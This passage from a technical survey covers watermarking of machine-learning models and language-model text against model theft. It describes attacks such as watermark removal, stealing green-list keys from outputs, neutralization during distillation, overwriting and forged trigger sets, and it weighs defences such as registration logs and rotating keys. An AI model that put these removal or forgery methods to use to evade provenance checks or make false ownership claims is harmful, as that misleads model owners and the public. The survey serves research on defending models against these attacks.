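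Lee and colleagues conclude that at least two non-adaptive and two adaptive attacks broke every scheme. They counted a watermark as broken once a model gave fewer than 80% of the secret answers, and their conclusion depends heavily on that threshold. Szyller and colleagues accept 50% for DAWN, and Lv and colleagues accept 30% for MEA-Defender. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 10% reduces the number of models that lost their watermark to non-adaptive further training from 36 to 19. Three of the five models with entangled watermarks were below 80% before any attack.

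The watermarks also resisted removal better on datasets with 100 or 200 classes, where the attacks usually lowered accuracy by more than five points. Results on CIFAR-10 may therefore overstate how easily an attacker could remove the watermark from a more complex classifier.

A thief can also leave the watermark in place and try to recognise the triggers, the queries the owner sends to test for it. For 38 of the 55 models, Lee and colleagues could tell triggers from ordinary images at least 85% of the time, which would let a thief's service answer the triggers at random. The scheme that resisted this best used ordinary photographs as triggers. A new key would not help much, since it would produce triggers of the same recognisable kind.

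### The Watermark Removal attack

Entangled watermarks did better than most in the 2021 tests, and several later schemes also bring triggers closer to ordinary inputs. Xiao and colleagues argue that researchers then overestimated these schemes because the usual removal methods are badly suited to entangled watermarks. In 2025 they designed the Watermark Removal attack specifically for entangled watermarks.

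The removal attack was tested on entangled watermarks, MEA-Defender, the margin-based scheme and Blend, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Two extraction attacks, each using 25,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNette, produced the surrogate models. The attacker then had full access to the surrogate's parameters and a small set of clean images, equal in size to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set (2,500 images) or 10% of the ImageNette training set (about 950).

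The table gives the watermark success rates on CIFAR-10 before and after removal, for the protected model and a surrogate. The second column gives the rate for a model that never had the watermark.

| Scheme | Unmarked model | Protected model | Surrogate | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled watermarks | 17.53% | 99.88% → 8.75% | 99.65% → 5.88% | 89.15% → 88.51% |
| MEA-Defender | 0.96% | 96.50% → 7.64% | 99.20% → 4.76% | 82.15% → 81.35% |
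| Margin-based | 10.00% | 100% → 4.00% | 10.00% → 2.00% | 71.32% → 71.11% |
| Blend | 1.53% | 99.95% → 9.80% | 39.44% → 2.81% | 89.97% → 88.75% |

Xiao and colleagues report that the attack reduced watermark success rates on the protected CIFAR-10 models by at least 88.79 percentage points and kept accuracy within 1.15 points of the original. On ImageNette, the attack brought every watermark's success rate below 11%, but accuracy fell by up to 2.07 points. MEA-Defender's success rate fell by only 76 points there because it started at 80%.

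They also write that the attack lowered every success rate below that of an unmarked model. Their figures support this for entangled watermarks and the margin-based scheme, but not for MEA-Defender or Blend. Out of 1,000 MEA-Defender triggers, a cleaned surrogate would still match about 48 and an unmarked model about 10. An owner might use that difference as evidence, but would have to show that an innocent model put through similar training could not also match 48. That may be hard, because the attack itself makes some of a model's answers more random.

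The attack improves on earlier methods less for surrogates than for protected models. An older method, feature shift tuning, left 24% of the entangled watermark and 58% of Blend in the protected models. On surrogates it left only 5% and 14%, while reducing accuracy by about two points. An owner worried about extraction has to test surrogates, so entangled watermarks were already vulnerable before anyone designed an attack for them.

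### Why entanglement did not protect the watermark

Many earlier removal methods work only if the model handles the watermark separately from its ordinary task. Some delete neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate, and others train the model on ordinary data until it forgets everything else. If triggers and ordinary inputs use the same features, the attacker can't easily damage one without the other. Xiao and colleagues express this in a formula for simple networks:

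$$\big\lVert \phi(X_w)\,\phi(X)^{\top} \big\rVert_2 \;\ge\; N_w N \cdot \mathcal{RE}$$

$X_w$ contains the $N_w$ triggers, $X$ contains $N$ ordinary inputs, and $\phi$ describes how the model's output for an input changes when its parameters change. The left side measures how much the model's answers to triggers and to ordinary inputs depend on the same parameters. Earlier work had linked this shared dependence to resistance against removal. $\mathcal{RE}$ measures entanglement, so more entanglement should mean more resistance.

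The proof assumes that certain products of gradients are never negative, which isn't true in general. The experiments are still consistent with its conclusion. The margin-based scheme has the least entanglement of the four, and the older methods removed its watermark most easily.

But entanglement doesn't fix another weakness. These schemes typically make a trigger by changing an ordinary input and giving it a different label. The model must therefore classify a photograph of a car differently from the same photograph with a stamp on it, so a class boundary has to run between them. The Watermark Removal attack disturbs the boundaries around ordinary inputs and uses the clean data to keep the model accurate. The attack doesn't require finding the stamp or knowing the target class.

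For the same reason, a new key would probably have made no difference, even for surrogates extracted after the change. A different stamp or target class moves the boundary but still leaves it close to ordinary inputs.

### Class-Feature Watermarks

Xiao and colleagues responded to their own attack with a scheme that uses no altered inputs. For CIFAR-10, the owner takes 150 photographs from ten classes unrelated to the model's task and trains the model to give them all the same label. No trigger has an unaltered version with a different label, so there is no boundary between the two for the attack to disturb. An unmarked model has not been trained to group these photographs, so it should spread them over many classes.

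The photographs have little in common, so extraction could easily pull them apart again. To prevent this, the owner adds a term to the training loss:

$$L_{CD^2} = \frac{1}{N_w^2} \sum_{i,j} \big| \big(r(x_j) - r(x_i)\big)\, V \big|$$

Here $r(x)$ is the model's representation of trigger $x$ just before the final layer, and $V$ contains the directions in which the representations of ordinary inputs vary most. Xiao and colleagues found that extraction and removal distort a model mainly along these directions. Training keeps the triggers' representations close together along them, so a distortion tends to move them all the same way. It also increases entanglement so that the watermark carries over to the surrogate.

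After a removal attack, many triggers no longer get the secret label, but they tend to move together into one other class. In one CIFAR-10 test, they moved from class 0 to class 3. The owner therefore checks for the watermark by adding up the shares of triggers that receive either label.

Xiao and colleagues tested the scheme on three image datasets, one text dataset and one dataset of spoken commands. By this combined measure, surrogates scored 81% to 97% before the Watermark Removal attack and 65% to 89% after it, while unmarked models scored 7% to 15%. The paper gives 70.15% as the lowest score after removal, but its detailed results include 64.67% for CIFAR-20, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20. The watermark lowered the protected model's accuracy by less than half a point on every dataset except ImageNette, where it lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

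Counting two labels makes a match easier, especially if the owner picks the second label after seeing the suspect's answers. Xiao and colleagues say the owner can predict the second label from how ordinary inputs vary within each class. An owner who relies on this prediction should include it in the dated commitment.

The same team designed both the attack and the watermark that survives it. The attack exploits triggers made from altered ordinary inputs. The new scheme has no such triggers, so its survival mainly confirms that the team fixed the weakness it had found. An attacker who knew the new method would target the model's tendency to group unrelated images together, which the watermark depends on. A result against that attacker would be much stronger evidence than the 65% to 89%.

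### Learning a text watermark from its output

An attacker can remove these classifier watermarks without learning the key. With a green-list text watermark, the attacker can also infer from the text which tokens the key favours. If a word follows a certain phrase far more often in the protected model's answers than in another model's, that word is probably on the green list for that phrase.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, automated this inference. Their attacker knows the scheme and its settings but not the key, and cannot query the detector or an unmarked version of the model. From 30,000 responses of up to 800 tokens each, the attacker builds an approximate list of the favoured tokens. The responses would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. The benefit of collecting more responses levelled off at around 10,000.

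The main target was a green-list scheme whose lists depend on the three preceding tokens and the candidate token itself. Researchers had considered it safe from forgery. With the approximate lists, about 80% of the attacker's own texts were of good quality and passed as watermarked by a detector with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. The lists also increased an ordinary paraphrasing model's success rate at removing the watermark from long texts, from at most 3% to between 76% and 90%.

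The scheme was easier to learn than its three-token context suggests. To help the mark survive rewording, the designers made each list depend on the candidate and only one of the context tokens, so the attacker had far fewer combinations to learn. When Jovanović and colleagues ran their attack without exploiting this, the forgery success rate fell from about 80% to below 50%. A variant that uses all three preceding tokens was harder to forge, but the ordinary paraphrasing model already removed the mark in 71% to 92% of texts.

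This attack is the clearest reason to change keys, since it depends on having many answers marked in the same way. But 10,000 responses is a small number for anyone distilling a model. At one request per second, an attacker would have them in less than three hours, or sooner with many accounts. A new key every month would therefore do little to stop such an attacker from learning the current one. Jovanović and colleagues also forged the mark when the owner used several keys at once.

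These results cover only protected models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All five schemes tested were of the green-list type, so the results may not apply to SynthID-Text. The experiments tested marked texts, not student models trained on them.

### Removing the mark before and after distillation

Pan and colleagues applied the idea to distillation. They trained Llama-7b on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from a watermarked teacher, GLM-4-9b-chat, and compared three ways to remove the watermark. The student's developer can have another model rewrite the training data, have it rewrite the data while avoiding tokens that the key seems to favour, or train on the original data and correct the student's token choices whenever it generates text. Pan and colleagues call the last method watermark neutralization.

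Pan and colleagues find the favoured tokens by comparing the student's predictions before and after it learns from the teacher's text. The attacker doesn't need further queries or knowledge of which scheme the owner uses. All of this work takes place on the attacker's computers, so the owner can't interfere by changing the key after the attacker has collected the data.

The table shows the median p-values when Pan and colleagues looked for the mark in the student's text.

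| Watermark and context length | Tokens tested | No removal | Plain rewriting | Targeted rewriting | Neutralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, none | 3,000 | $3 \times 10^{-81}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| Green list, one token | 30,000 | $8 \times 10^{-79}$ | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| Green list, two tokens | 1,000,000 | $2 \times 10^{-23}$ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
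| SynthID-Text, none | 3,000 | $1 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.81 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| SynthID-Text, one token | 30,000 | $2 \times 10^{-28}$ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |
| SynthID-Text, two tokens | 1,000,000 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Plain rewriting weakened the watermarks but left strong evidence of the two green-list watermarks with the shortest contexts. Targeted rewriting left no sign of any of the watermarks. Pan and colleagues prefer neutralization because it takes little computation and the student model keeps more of what it learned. On three benchmarks, the neutralized student's scores were comparable to those of a student with the watermark left in.

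The reported figures suggest that some of the mark remains after neutralization, although the paper describes the removal as thorough. For the green-list watermark with a one-token context, the p-value was 0.099 with 10,000 tokens, 0.034 with 20,000 and 0.012 with 30,000. These correspond to 1.3, 1.8 and 2.2 standard deviations, which grow with the square root of the number of tokens, as they would if a small constant bias remained. If the trend continued, a test on 300,000 tokens would reach about seven standard deviations, or a p-value of around one in a trillion. The attacker could apply a stronger correction, but without the key would not know how strong it needed to be.

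The rows for two-token contexts show why choosing a context length is hard. Pan and colleagues confirmed that a student mainly inherits the key's preferences after common phrases, which are also the easiest preferences for the attacker to learn. A longer context therefore hides the key better but leaves less of the watermark in the student. With a three-token context, a million tokens of the student's text were not enough to detect either watermark, even though nobody had tried to remove them.

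However, those negative results depend on the detector. Pan and colleagues scored the student's tokens one by one, whereas the whole-text test by Chang and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in most students at that context length. Targeted rewriting may defeat that test too, but the p-values in the table are not enough to tell.

### When is a distillation defence broken?

These experiments use different standards for success, which makes their conclusions hard to compare.

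| Test | The watermark counts as removed when | Limit on the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Lukas and colleagues | The score is one that unmarked models exceed at least 5% of the time | Five points of accuracy |
| Lee and colleagues | The model gives fewer than 80% of the secret answers | Five points of accuracy |
| Jovanović and colleagues | A detector with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 misses the text | The paraphrase must keep the meaning |
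| Pan and colleagues | The p-value is above 0.01 | No fixed limit |

A ten-class surrogate that gives 50 of 100 secret answers has lost its watermark by the standard of Lee and colleagues, but most of the schemes that Lukas and colleagues tested would still identify it as a copy under their own standard.

Researchers also disagree about the attacker's resources. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim about a defence means little until its designers specify how many queries the attacker can send, how many different prompts the attacker has, and what the API allows. They don't count anything the attacker does on their own computers toward the resources an attack uses, because the provider can't control it.

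Antidistillation sampling alters a teacher's text so that students learn less from it. It isn't a watermark, but it shows how much test results depend on assumptions about the attacker. Its designers had tested it against an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues kept the same 5,231 mathematics problems and the same models but changed the attack. Deleting repeated passages from the collected answers raised the student's accuracy considerably. With twice as many queries as prompts, the student recovered almost all of the lost accuracy at the three weakest settings of the defence. When the API also let the attacker choose the first word of each answer, accuracy rose by about another five points.

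They also suggest allowing the attacker at least as many queries per prompt as an honest customer would need to get a good answer. If a defence makes some answers worse, honest customers will ask again until they get a good one.

Libon and colleagues say their framework also applies to watermarks, where the attacker must both train a good student and avoid detection. By that standard, testing only a freshly extracted surrogate is inadequate, because the attacker can run both the Watermark Removal attack and neutralization on their own computers. Placing no limit on this computation may overstate the threat from methods that retrain a very large model, but neutralization needs little computing.

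A test must count the attacker's queries both in total and per key, because every answer can help train the student but only answers marked under the same key help the attacker learn that key. The test should therefore limit the answers per key to the number the attacker could collect while that key is in use, which for a static watermark is the whole life of the service. Whether the watermark is static or dynamic, the attacker should have unlimited time to work on the finished student.

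## Handling overwriting and rival ownership claims

Besides trying to remove the owner's watermark, a thief can add their own to a finished surrogate. Researchers call this overwriting, or a piracy attack when the thief does it to dispute ownership and claim to be the rightful owner. In an ambiguity attack, the thief leaves the model unchanged, looks for inputs that already get the answers they want, and presents those inputs as a trigger set.

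A judge who tests both the disputed model and the owner's model would see different results in each case.

| What the thief did | Owner's mark in disputed model | Thief's mark in disputed model | Thief's mark in owner's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a mark that destroyed the first | Missing | Present | Missing |
| Added a mark beside the first | Present | Present | Missing |
| Forged a trigger set, model unchanged | Present | Present | Present if the model is an exact copy, uncertain if it is a surrogate |

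If the owner's mark is gone, the disputed model looks like one that the thief trained and marked independently. If both marks are there, the judge can ask each side for an earlier version of its model. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as central to the dispute, since the true owner can produce an unmarked original and a version with only its own mark. For a response watermark such as DAWN, the judge would have to query the owner's model through the API, because the model itself carries no mark. Comparing models doesn't reliably expose a forged trigger set, because the set may work on both models.

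### When the second mark destroys the first

In *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Nagai, Uchida and colleagues wrote 256 bits into one layer of an image classifier. To read a bit, the owner multiplies the layer's averaged parameters by secret numbers, adds up the results and checks the sign. The researchers then wrote a second string into the same layer with a different key. The table shows the percentage of the original bits that came out wrong, which is about 50% when the mark is completely erased.

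| Length of second mark | Layer with 576 averaged parameters | 1,152 | 2,304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 31% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 512 bits | 41% | 24% | 7% |
| 1,024 bits | 51% | 43% | 20% |
| 2,048 bits | 53% | 51% | 36% |

A longer second string puts more conditions on the same parameters and moves them further from the values that held the first string. In the two larger layers, the classifier's error rate stayed at or below 8%, about the same as without a watermark. A damaged watermark can still be evidence. At a bit error rate of 36%, about 91 of the 256 bits are wrong. If each bit from an unrelated model has a 50% chance of matching, the chance of that few errors is less than three in a million.

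This overwriting attack requires the marked model file. Distillation alone erased the bit string in the same study, so a thief who extracts the model that way has no watermark left to overwrite.

With a response watermark, the attacker can overwrite the mark in the collected outputs before training the surrogate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *High-frequency Matters* on networks that edit images, for example by removing rain from photographs. The owner hides a small picture in every output, and a surrogate trained on those outputs learns to reproduce it. Without the attack, the owner recovered the picture from all the surrogates' outputs. When the attacker hid a different picture in the collected outputs before training, the owner recovered the original from at most 10%.

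Chen and colleagues then trained the owner's system against a simulated overwriter, which brought recovery from surrogates back to 100%. They concede that an attacker could still filter out the fine detail that contains the mark. They also found that the earlier detector could lead an owner to accuse the wrong person, because it reported the owner's picture in images that contained only the attacker's. It had learned to do this whenever an image had anything hidden in it. They mitigated the problem by also training the detector on outputs from an unmarked surrogate.

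Newer image watermarks have the same weakness. In *FiLM-CAM* (2026), embedding a second watermark just once reduced the first mark to near chance in all four methods tested. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that the attacker's mark was much easier to read than the victim's. Both results concern marks in images, not in models trained on those images.

### When both marks survive

When a thief overwrites a classifier's trigger-set watermark, the owner's mark and the thief's mark often both remain in the model. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) gave an attacker the marked model and 5,000 of its training images, and the attacker needed at most ten passes through the data to add a second mark of the same kind. The owner's mark had started at or near 100% in every case.

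| Task | Adi-style triggers: owner's mark | Thief's mark | Stamped triggers: owner's mark | Thief's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 49% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Faces | 53% | 98% | 83% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Adi and colleagues suggested settling rival ownership claims by training the disputed model a little further and seeing which mark fades, since the original should last longer. Li and colleagues repeated this procedure and found the opposite, so the test would have identified the thief as the owner. On digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the thief's mark averaged 82% after the extra training and the owner's averaged 57%.

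A more robust mark survives overwriting better but doesn't stop a thief from adding another. *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds each trigger from two training images, much as MEA-Defender does. After overwriting, the owner's mark verified at 100% on four datasets, while marks from four older schemes verified at 68% to 85% on CIFAR-10. But the thief's mark also verified at 100%. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) reports the same outcome for a mark in the weights.

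*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) marks a language model by changing the stored vector of a secret trigger word. After an attacker added a second mark in the same way, the owner's mark verified at 98.43% and the attacker's at 99.67%.

Most of the evidence on classifiers dates from 2018 to 2023. Apart from the image-editing experiment, these tests overwrite the owner's model instead of a surrogate. *WGLE* (2025), which marks graph neural networks, tests overwriting and extraction, but only separately. A surrogate usually starts with a weaker mark, so the same loss would leave less of the mark to detect.

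None of these studies tests overwriting the mark in a distilled language model. The closest evidence comes from Chang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on unmarked text can hide a one-token watermark from their closed-model test. Fine-tuning on text marked with the thief's own key might hide the owner's mark in the same way and add a rival one.

### Forging a trigger set

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, forged trigger sets without changing any of the model's parameters. The forger picks some images $T_b$, gives them random labels $y$, and adds faint noise $T_n$. The forger then adjusts only the noise:

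$$\min_{T_n}\; L_c\big(f(\hat{W},\, T_b + \eta T_n),\, y\big), \qquad \eta = 0.04$$

$L_c$ measures how far the model's answers are from the chosen labels, and $\hat{W}$ stands for the fixed parameters. After 100 seconds of computing, the model gave the chosen label to every forged image. The forger took 50 seconds to forge a 256-bit string in the weights by searching for a key that would read the desired bits from the existing parameters. Neither attack needed the training data.

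Further training doesn't expose the forgery either. When Fan and colleagues retrained a marked CIFAR-10 model to classify CIFAR-100 images, it kept 25% of the real triggers and 27.8% of the forged ones. They also prove that forgery is always possible if the test of a model's ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on the watermark.

They create that dependence with a passport, a secret input that sets the scaling and shifting factors in some of the model's layers. The model works normally with the right passport and badly with a forged one. But Yiming Chen and colleagues later made substitute passports that kept accuracy high, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*.

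Li and colleagues propose null embedding, which makes the owner's bit string a constraint on how the model learns to classify ordinary inputs. A second string added later conflicts with the first and ruins accuracy. In their experiments, relearning the task under the second string took about ten times as much computation as training a new model.

These methods protect a copied file, but they don't prevent a rival claim over a surrogate, because the thief trains the surrogate as a separate network and can build a passport or null embedding into it from the start. The owner also can't change a null embedding often, since it can be added only during the model's initial training.

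### What a timestamp settles

Registration can help with surrogates because it relies on a dated commitment, as DAWN does, rather than on preventing a second watermark. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, the commitment covers the owner's identity, the model, the triggers and their labels. Including the identity matters because, as Boenisch explains, someone else could claim a watermark that has no link to its owner.

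Suppose an owner registers a model and its trigger set on 3 February and opens the API a week later. In April a thief extracts a surrogate and adds a second mark, then registers both on 2 May. The judge finds both marks in the surrogate, but the owner's registration is earlier, and the thief couldn't have registered the surrogate before it existed. Nor could the thief have registered a forged trigger set before the API opened, since computing one requires the model. But the earlier date doesn't help the owner if overwriting has destroyed the owner's mark.

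The registration must cover the model as well as the mark. Li and colleagues point out that DAWN's rule favours whoever registers first, so a thief who registers a mark before the owner does can win. If a registry accepted marks without models, the thief could register a mark months before adding it to a surrogate.

### False claims against independent models

An early timestamp shows that the accuser chose the triggers before the dispute, but not that an independent model would respond to them differently from a copy. Suppose a dishonest company registers a model and 100 triggers with secret answers on 3 February. In June, another developer trains a competing model on its own data, and that model also gives the secret answers. If the company accuses the developer of copying, the accusation is false even though the company's timestamp is genuine and earlier.

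Liu and colleagues made such triggers from adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause a model to misclassify them. These changes often fool other models trained for the same task. The accuser trains several models and looks for a changed image $\hat{x}$ to which they all give the same wrong answer $y$:

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\; L\big(F_A(\hat{x}),\, y\big) + \sum_{F} \beta_F\, L\big(F(\hat{x}),\, y\big)$$

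The accuser registers the model $F_A$. The other models $F$ help the trick work more widely, and $\beta_F$ is the weight given to each one.

The table gives results against independent models with different architectures and training data. The strict threshold is the lowest score among the copies the judge makes for comparison. The middle threshold is the average score of copies and independent models.

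| Target and scheme | Triggers matched | Middle threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adi-style triggers | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10, entangled watermarks | 69.3% | 32.9% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DAWN | 69.3% | 38.5% | 76.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition, Adi-style triggers | 68.4% | 42.4% | 59.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition, DAWN | 68.0% | 26.0% | 45.0% |

Amazon Rekognition is a commercial image-analysis service, and the researchers knew neither its architecture nor its training data. They write that the attack beat even the strict threshold for every scheme except one that isn't in this table. However, their figures show that it also fell short of that threshold against DAWN on CIFAR-10.

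The attack takes little compute. For CIFAR-10, training ten helper models and computing the triggers would take a little over three hours on one GPU. The attack can work even if the accuser's model is worse than the suspect's. But the accuser needs data similar to the suspect's training data, so the attack may not work against models trained on rare or private data.

A judge can test the triggers on several independently trained models and reject the claim if those models match too. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser could learn to evade this check by bringing many disputes, so the judge should limit or charge for them. The judge could also choose the triggers, but would then have to take part before every release. That wouldn't work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries. DAWN's customers could instead regularly sign a short code covering all their recent queries, so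 that the owner couldn't alter the queries later. An accuser could still collude with a customer.

Honest developers should register their models before release, even if they never plan to accuse anyone. If a model has no registration date, an accuser can query it first and design triggers that work on that model alone. Testing those triggers on the judge's independent models would then not expose the trick. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamp.

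The owner of a text watermark could cheat in a similar way by searching for a key that falsely flags unrelated models and registering it early. Chang and colleagues found that some keys do this unusually often. As a safeguard, the registry could supply part of the random input to each key. A judge can also ask for evidence beyond the watermark. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) suggests records of training data, compute logs or electricity bills.

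### A registration log for monthly keys

An owner who changes keys must register each one before using it. In a dispute, the owner must also show that they chose the key before seeing the suspect model.

Suppose an owner marks a language model's text with a new key every month, from $K_1$ in January to $K_{12}$ in December. The owner keeps a log in which each entry commits to the key, the model version, the test, its threshold and the dates of use. Each entry also contains a code computed from the previous one, so the owner can't insert or delete entries later without breaking the chain. A thief collects answers from the model in March and April, registers a student model on 20 May and starts selling it in June. The dispute reaches a judge the following January.

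| Key | Registered | In use | Expected result on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$, $K_2$ | 29 December, 30 January | January, February | No match |
| $K_3$ | 26 February | March | Match |
| $K_4$ | 30 March | April | Match |
| $K_5$ | 29 April | May | No match |
| $K_6$, $K_7$ | 30 May, 29 June | June, July | No match |
| $K_8$ | 9 August, eight days late | August | No match |
| $K_9$ to $K_{12}$ | Before each month began | September to December | No match |

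The owner registered $K_3$ and $K_4$ before the thief registered the student, so the dates support the claim. Keys from $K_6$ onwards are a useful control because the thief had finished training before $K_6$ came into use. A match with any of them would suggest that the test is unreliable or that the thief trained the student further on newer answers.

The late entry for $K_8$ would matter if another thief collected answers in the first days of August and registered a student on 7 August. The owner's registration of $K_8$ would then come two days too late, so the judge couldn't rule out that the owner had picked the key after seeing the student.

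The owner should open all twelve entries for the judge, not just the two that match. Commitments hide their contents, so an owner could register a hundred possible keys for March and later reveal only the one that fits the suspect. To prevent this, the owner can announce in advance that the log will have one entry a month and that no other log counts. The judge then knows there were twelve candidates, and the owner has to allow for twelve tests when setting the threshold.

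An owner who uses DAWN would also have to register each customer's growing trigger set. Monthly registration for 1,000 customers makes 12,000 sets a year, although one code can cover all the sets in each month's entry. The owner should register often, because a thief could otherwise extract a surrogate and register it first.

Opening the log reveals old keys, so the judge should examine them in private. If $K_3$ leaked, anyone with a student model trained on March answers could use it to check whether they had removed the mark. The key currently in use would stay secret, whereas with a static watermark the judge would see the owner's only key.

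## Changing the secret key over time

An owner can replace the secret key on a schedule, for example by registering a new one every month. Two other practices look similar. With a key pool, the owner holds several keys at once and draws one at random for each query. Many text watermarks compute a new list of favoured tokens from the nearby text at every step, but the secret used to compute the lists stays the same.

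Replacing the key on a schedule limits how many answers an attacker can collect under one key. With a pool of keys, the attacker collects answers watermarked with several keys, but the owner may keep the same pool for years. Lists computed from nearby text vary with that text while the secret key stays the same, so a watermark that uses them is static unless the owner also replaces the key.

### Lists that change while the secret stays fixed

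*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) compares text watermarks by how often their "key" changes. In its table, the key of SynthID-Text changes with every token, and the key of Unigram, a green-list scheme with one fixed list, never changes. "Key" here means the preferences that apply at one point in the text, which the scheme computes from nearby words and a secret value. A phrase that selects a certain list in January selects the same list in December, so an attacker who collects text all year keeps learning about the same lists.

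KeyedLex changes its green list once per sentence. A program labels each word as a noun, verb or one of 11 other classes, then computes each class's share of the sentence. Sentences with similar shares fall into the same group, and there are four groups in all. Each group has its own green list, and a sentence's group determines the list for the next sentence. All four lists come from one secret seed. The detector tries every list on every sentence, so rewording the previous sentence doesn't by itself hide the watermark.

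With OPT-1.3B, the best forger got 33% of its texts accepted as marked by KeyedLex, compared with 94% for a green list that depends on one preceding token. The most damaging edit removed 53% of KeyedLex's detection signal, compared with 66% for SynthID-Text. KeyedLex is therefore a compromise between resisting forgery and surviving edits. It is still a static watermark because its seed never changes.

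One of the forgery tests also shows whether a student model inherits the watermark. The attacker fine-tuned a copy of the model on 10,000 watermarked texts, and the detector then checked 200-token texts from the copy at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Watermark | What selects the preferences | Student's texts flagged, OPT-1.3B | Student's texts flagged, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing, the list is fixed | 97% | 100% |
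| SIR | Meaning of the preceding text | 87% | 94% |
| One-token green list | Previous token | 57% | 83% |
| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 22% | 56% |
| SynthID-Text | Previous few tokens | 5% | 9% |

Carmona and colleagues count a high rate as a failure because a forger could use the student to write harmful text and blame the provider, but an owner looking for copies would count it as a success. SynthID-Text looks best against forgery, and its rate here is at or near the false-positive rate. However, 200 tokens is a short sample, and an owner could test far more. A watermark that an attacker can't imitate by training a student also leaves little evidence in a student.

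### Replacing the key on a schedule

To replace a key, the owner generates a new one at random, registers it and switches the servers to it at a set time. The owner then moves the old key to a secure archive for later tests.

In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues discuss how often to change the key. The owner could replace it after releasing $N$ marked samples, but they write that the best $N$ is unclear. The owner would have to choose $N$ by testing the best attack known at the time.

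Their own experiments give a rough idea of how many responses an attacker needs. The attacker learned the favoured tokens of a green-list watermark from varying numbers of responses, then tried to write harmful text that the detector would accept as the provider's. With 100 responses or fewer, at most 9% of attempts succeeded. The success rate rose substantially beyond 500 responses, and at 10,000 it reached 79% for an attacker with access to the provider's model and 63% for one with a weaker model.

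By these figures, the owner would have to replace the key after a few hundred responses. An attacker can collect that many in minutes, so even a daily schedule is too slow. Giving each customer a separate key would help more. The owner could replace a customer's key after a few hundred of that customer's responses, and an attacker who opened more accounts would get only small samples under many keys. But the owner would then have to store and test a huge number of keys, and a student trained on all those accounts would learn very little about any one key.

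A safe $N$ also has to allow for future attacks, because an attacker can save the model's answers and analyze them later with new methods.

### Minute-by-minute keys in TimeMark

Che, Du and Gao (2026), in *TimeMark*, describe a scheme that can change keys every minute. They designed it to establish when a model wrote a text, so that a court could tell which of two similar documents came first. Each key comes from the one before:

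$$K_t = H(K_{t-1})$$

$H$ is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so someone who holds today's key can't work out yesterday's. A hardware security module, which is a tamper-resistant device, stores the full history of keys. The provider keeps no past keys, so it can't write a text today and make it look a year old. In a dispute, the module supplies the keys for the relevant period, and an examiner tries each one on the text.

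In the experiment, the scheme correctly dated all 800 marked texts and assigned no date to any of 800 unmarked ones. The texts were unedited and at least 945 tokens long, and the detector had only five keys to choose from, the right one and its four neighbours. Che and colleagues calculate that a wrong key has about a one in 21 million chance of passing the final check. A year of one-minute windows contains 525,600 keys, so searching them all could have up to a 2.5% chance of finding at least one false match.

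An owner could use the chain of keys to simplify registration. The first key determines all the later ones, so a single dated commitment to it would cover the whole series, and a judge could recompute any later key from the first.

The same property makes leaks worse, because anyone who obtains the key for March can hash it repeatedly to get the key for every later month. If the owner instead draws each key independently, a leak of the March key exposes only that key. An owner could combine the two approaches by adding fresh randomness to the chain from time to time and registering each addition.

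TimeMark's watermark is a poor choice for detecting copies. Its token lists depend on a hash of all the text generated so far, and a new random bit string for each answer determines which half of the vocabulary to favour at each point. A student model would almost never see the same full context twice, and even if it did, the preference would often be reversed, so it would probably inherit nothing detectable. Che and colleagues didn't test this, since they were not trying to detect copies.

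### Drawing keys from a pool

If the owner picks a random key for each query, an attacker who tries to learn the favoured tokens sees several sets of preferences mixed together. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this defence in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* by giving an attacker 2.2 million tokens of Llama-2-7B text marked with a green-list watermark. With one key, the attacker used watermark stealing (learning the preferences from marked text) to forge the mark in 91% of attempts. The success rate fell to 13% with three keys and to nearly zero with more than seven.

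But a pool of keys also makes the mark easier to remove. The attacker asks the model several times to continue the same unfinished sentence and records the next token each time. Different keys favour different tokens, so the frequencies over many keys are close to those of the unmarked model. The attacker draws a token according to these frequencies, adds it to the sentence and repeats the process. This removed the mark in 36.2% of attempts with three keys and in over 97% with more than seven, where the text was about as fluent as unmarked text.

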